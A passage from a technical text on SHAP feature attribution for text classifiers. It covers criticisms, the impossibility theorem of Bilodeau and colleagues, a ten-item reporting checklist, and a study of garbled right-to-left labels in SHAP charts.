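One argument is about how the value function should handle absent features. Replacing them independently of the rest produces unnatural inputs, as masking text also does. Averaging over realistic inputs avoids this, but makes the scores depend on which features count as players. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 once either A or B is known, so that each gets 1/2. Now add a feature C always equal to B. The model's output stays the same for every realistic input, but A's score falls to 1/3. In an audit for discrimination, adding a copy of a feature could change the apparent influence of all the others.

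SHAP's usual text masker avoids the averaging, so it doesn't have this exact problem, but it has a related one because splitting a word into more tokens can change the other words' scores. The objection is a good reason to choose the units before computing the scores, but it doesn't justify rejecting them.

Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom, since adding two games together has no obvious meaning. The reply to this objection is stronger. Young's theorem, discussed earlier, derives the Shapley value without assuming additivity, and additivity lets users subtract one class's scores from another's.

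Suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each with an average of zero, and a particular input has the values 10, 2 and 0.1. The output is 2, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 2/3, even though the largest value is 100 times the smallest. This is a sensible way to divide credit, because the expected output is zero unless all three values are known. But the scores don't show a user which feature would be most effective to change.

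#### What people ask for

Kumar and colleagues, drawing on research in philosophy and psychology, argue that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP makes this kind of comparison, but always with the base value, which may not be an outcome anyone expected. For a text, the base value is the model's output for a row of mask symbols, and few readers have that in mind when they ask why a review was classified as positive.

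People also select causes instead of averaging over all of them. In an example that Kumar and colleagues cite, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. People prefer the temperature as the explanation for why its wings differ from those of other beetles, because neither mutation is necessary.

The Shapley values partly match this preference. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, the same values as for "refund", "demanded" and "urgently" in the earlier example. For a beetle with only one mutation, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, and the scores no longer reflect that the other mutation could have had the same effect.

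User studies give some reason for caution. Kumar and colleagues cite one study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and trusted it too much, and another that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. SHAP scores alone also did not help the largest observer model in Delaunay's test.

Kumar and colleagues accept the use of the scores in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. For example, a reader can use them to see how much of the rise in log-odds over the masked text is credited to each word, on average over all orders of adding the words. Asking which word is most important is too vague, because it leaves open what importance means.

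#### Relevant words with a score of zero

A related criticism uses a definition from logic, in which a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the examples to models that predict numbers.

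A relevant word can score 0. In the altered version of "not bad film", "not" and "bad" together guarantee a positive label, but neither does so alone, so both are relevant. Yet "bad" scores 0 when its positive and negative effects cancel.

These results show that a word can be relevant despite a low SHAP score. They don't show that the score is a wrong average, because relevance concerns which words guarantee a label, while SHAP measures average changes in the classifier's numerical output. An auditor who needs to know whether a classifier can do without a word should test that directly rather than infer it from a score near zero.

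### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit that applies to every complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if it satisfies local accuracy. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

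Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in one feature raises or lowers a model's output, and decides by looking at the scores. Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers for models of one kind, and specificity is the guaranteed rate for the other kind. The theorem states that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves the same, with 0.5 for each.

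The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but have the same score. This is possible because the score also depends on the model's outputs at the baseline, far from the input. One can leave the model unchanged near the input and adjust it elsewhere until the score takes any desired value.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether their worst-case theorem matters for typical models. For a simple family of random one-variable models, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at identifying which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature affected it locally. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tables,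 but no method clearly beat chance on images.

One could reply that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to SHAP explanations of text. The theorem assumes that a feature can take a continuous range of values, and the researchers say the proof also extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but in a SHAP explanation a word is only present or absent.

The same problem appears in the running example, where each word has only two states, present or deleted. The classifier for "not bad film" and its additive surrogate have identical SHAP scores, yet deleting "bad" lowers the classifier's output by 1.5 and raises the surrogate's by 0.25. A user cannot predict from the scores alone which will happen. The theorem is also directly relevant to replacing a word, since a vocabulary contains thousands of alternatives.

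Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to find out whether a classifier's output depends on names, one can swap the names in many texts and compare the outputs. SHAP can suggest which words to test, but the evidence comes from the test. Testing is especially important because developers can deliberately build models that make such explanations misleading.

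### What to report with the scores

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use additive attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not an established standard. The right-hand column shows what an entry could look like for a transformer that classifies film reviews:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | DistilBERT trained on film reviews; log-odds of "positive" |
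| 2. Units and display | Whole words; signed scores without rescaling |
| 3. Baseline | The same review with every word masked |
| 4. Value function | One mask symbol for each absent word |
| 5. Choice of coalitions | Kernel SHAP with paired sampling |
| 6. Axioms | Local accuracy exact; the others approximate because of sampling |
| 7. Computation and uncertainty | 4,000 coalitions, five seeds, spread between seeds |
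| 8. Sanity check | Result of repeating the analysis with random model weights |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Comparison with random words; changes after small edits |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Unnatural masked texts; strong interactions between words |

Items 3 and 4 are easy to omit because the software has defaults for them, but nobody can reproduce the scores without them. Item 8 is less informative for SHAP than for some gradient methods. SHAP uses only the model's outputs, so its scores will usually change if randomizing the weights changes those outputs. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence that the original scores were useful.

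Infidelity, one of the accepted measures for item 9, is the mean squared difference between the change that the scores predict and the actual change. It directly tests the misreading described at the start of this section. For the three single-word deletions in "not bad film", the errors are 1.75, 1.75 and 0, so infidelity is about 2.0 in squared log-odds. The prediction has log-odds of only 1. A reader who saw this figure would know not to use the scores as deletion effects.

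The checklist would be more useful for text if it also required authors to report the effect of deleting each word they discuss. Reporting that "bad" scores −0.25 and that removing it lowers the log-odds by 1.5 takes one sentence and prevents the most likely mistake, which is reading the score as that effect.

### When readers cannot read the labels

Correct scores don't help the reader if the chart garbles the words. Zia and Malik (*When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, September 2026) examined SHAP and LIME charts for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which are written from right to left. The scores were valid, but the charts often showed letters in the wrong order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, the charts also separated letters that should join.

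The fault lay in Matplotlib, the plotting library that draws the labels. To measure it, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language, read the images with text-recognition software, and compared the results with the original words. The error rate is the number of character edits needed to recover a word, divided by its length. They compared two versions of Matplotlib, with and without a common workaround that reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting:

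| Language | Version 3.10.8, default | Version 3.10.8, workaround | Version 3.11.0, default | Version 3.11.0, workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The newer version, released in June 2026, largely repairs the default labels. It also breaks the workaround, because Matplotlib now reorders text that the workaround has already reordered. Code that produced readable Arabic charts before the update can now produce unreadable ones without an error message. The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew mostly come from the text-recognition software, which made similar or more errors on larger, correctly drawn words.

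Zia and Malik's own package, SHAP-RTL, draws the labels separately and had the same low error rates with both versions. But it turns the labels into images, which screen readers can't read. The charts still run from left to right, and no native speakers tested whether the corrected versions were easier to understand.

The study used word-counting classifiers, but the drawing problem doesn't depend on which model produced the scores. Transformers add another difficulty because a token may be only a fragment of an Arabic-script word. Letters in these words change shape depending on their neighbours, so a fragment has no correct form on its own. Charts for these languages therefore need scores for whole words.
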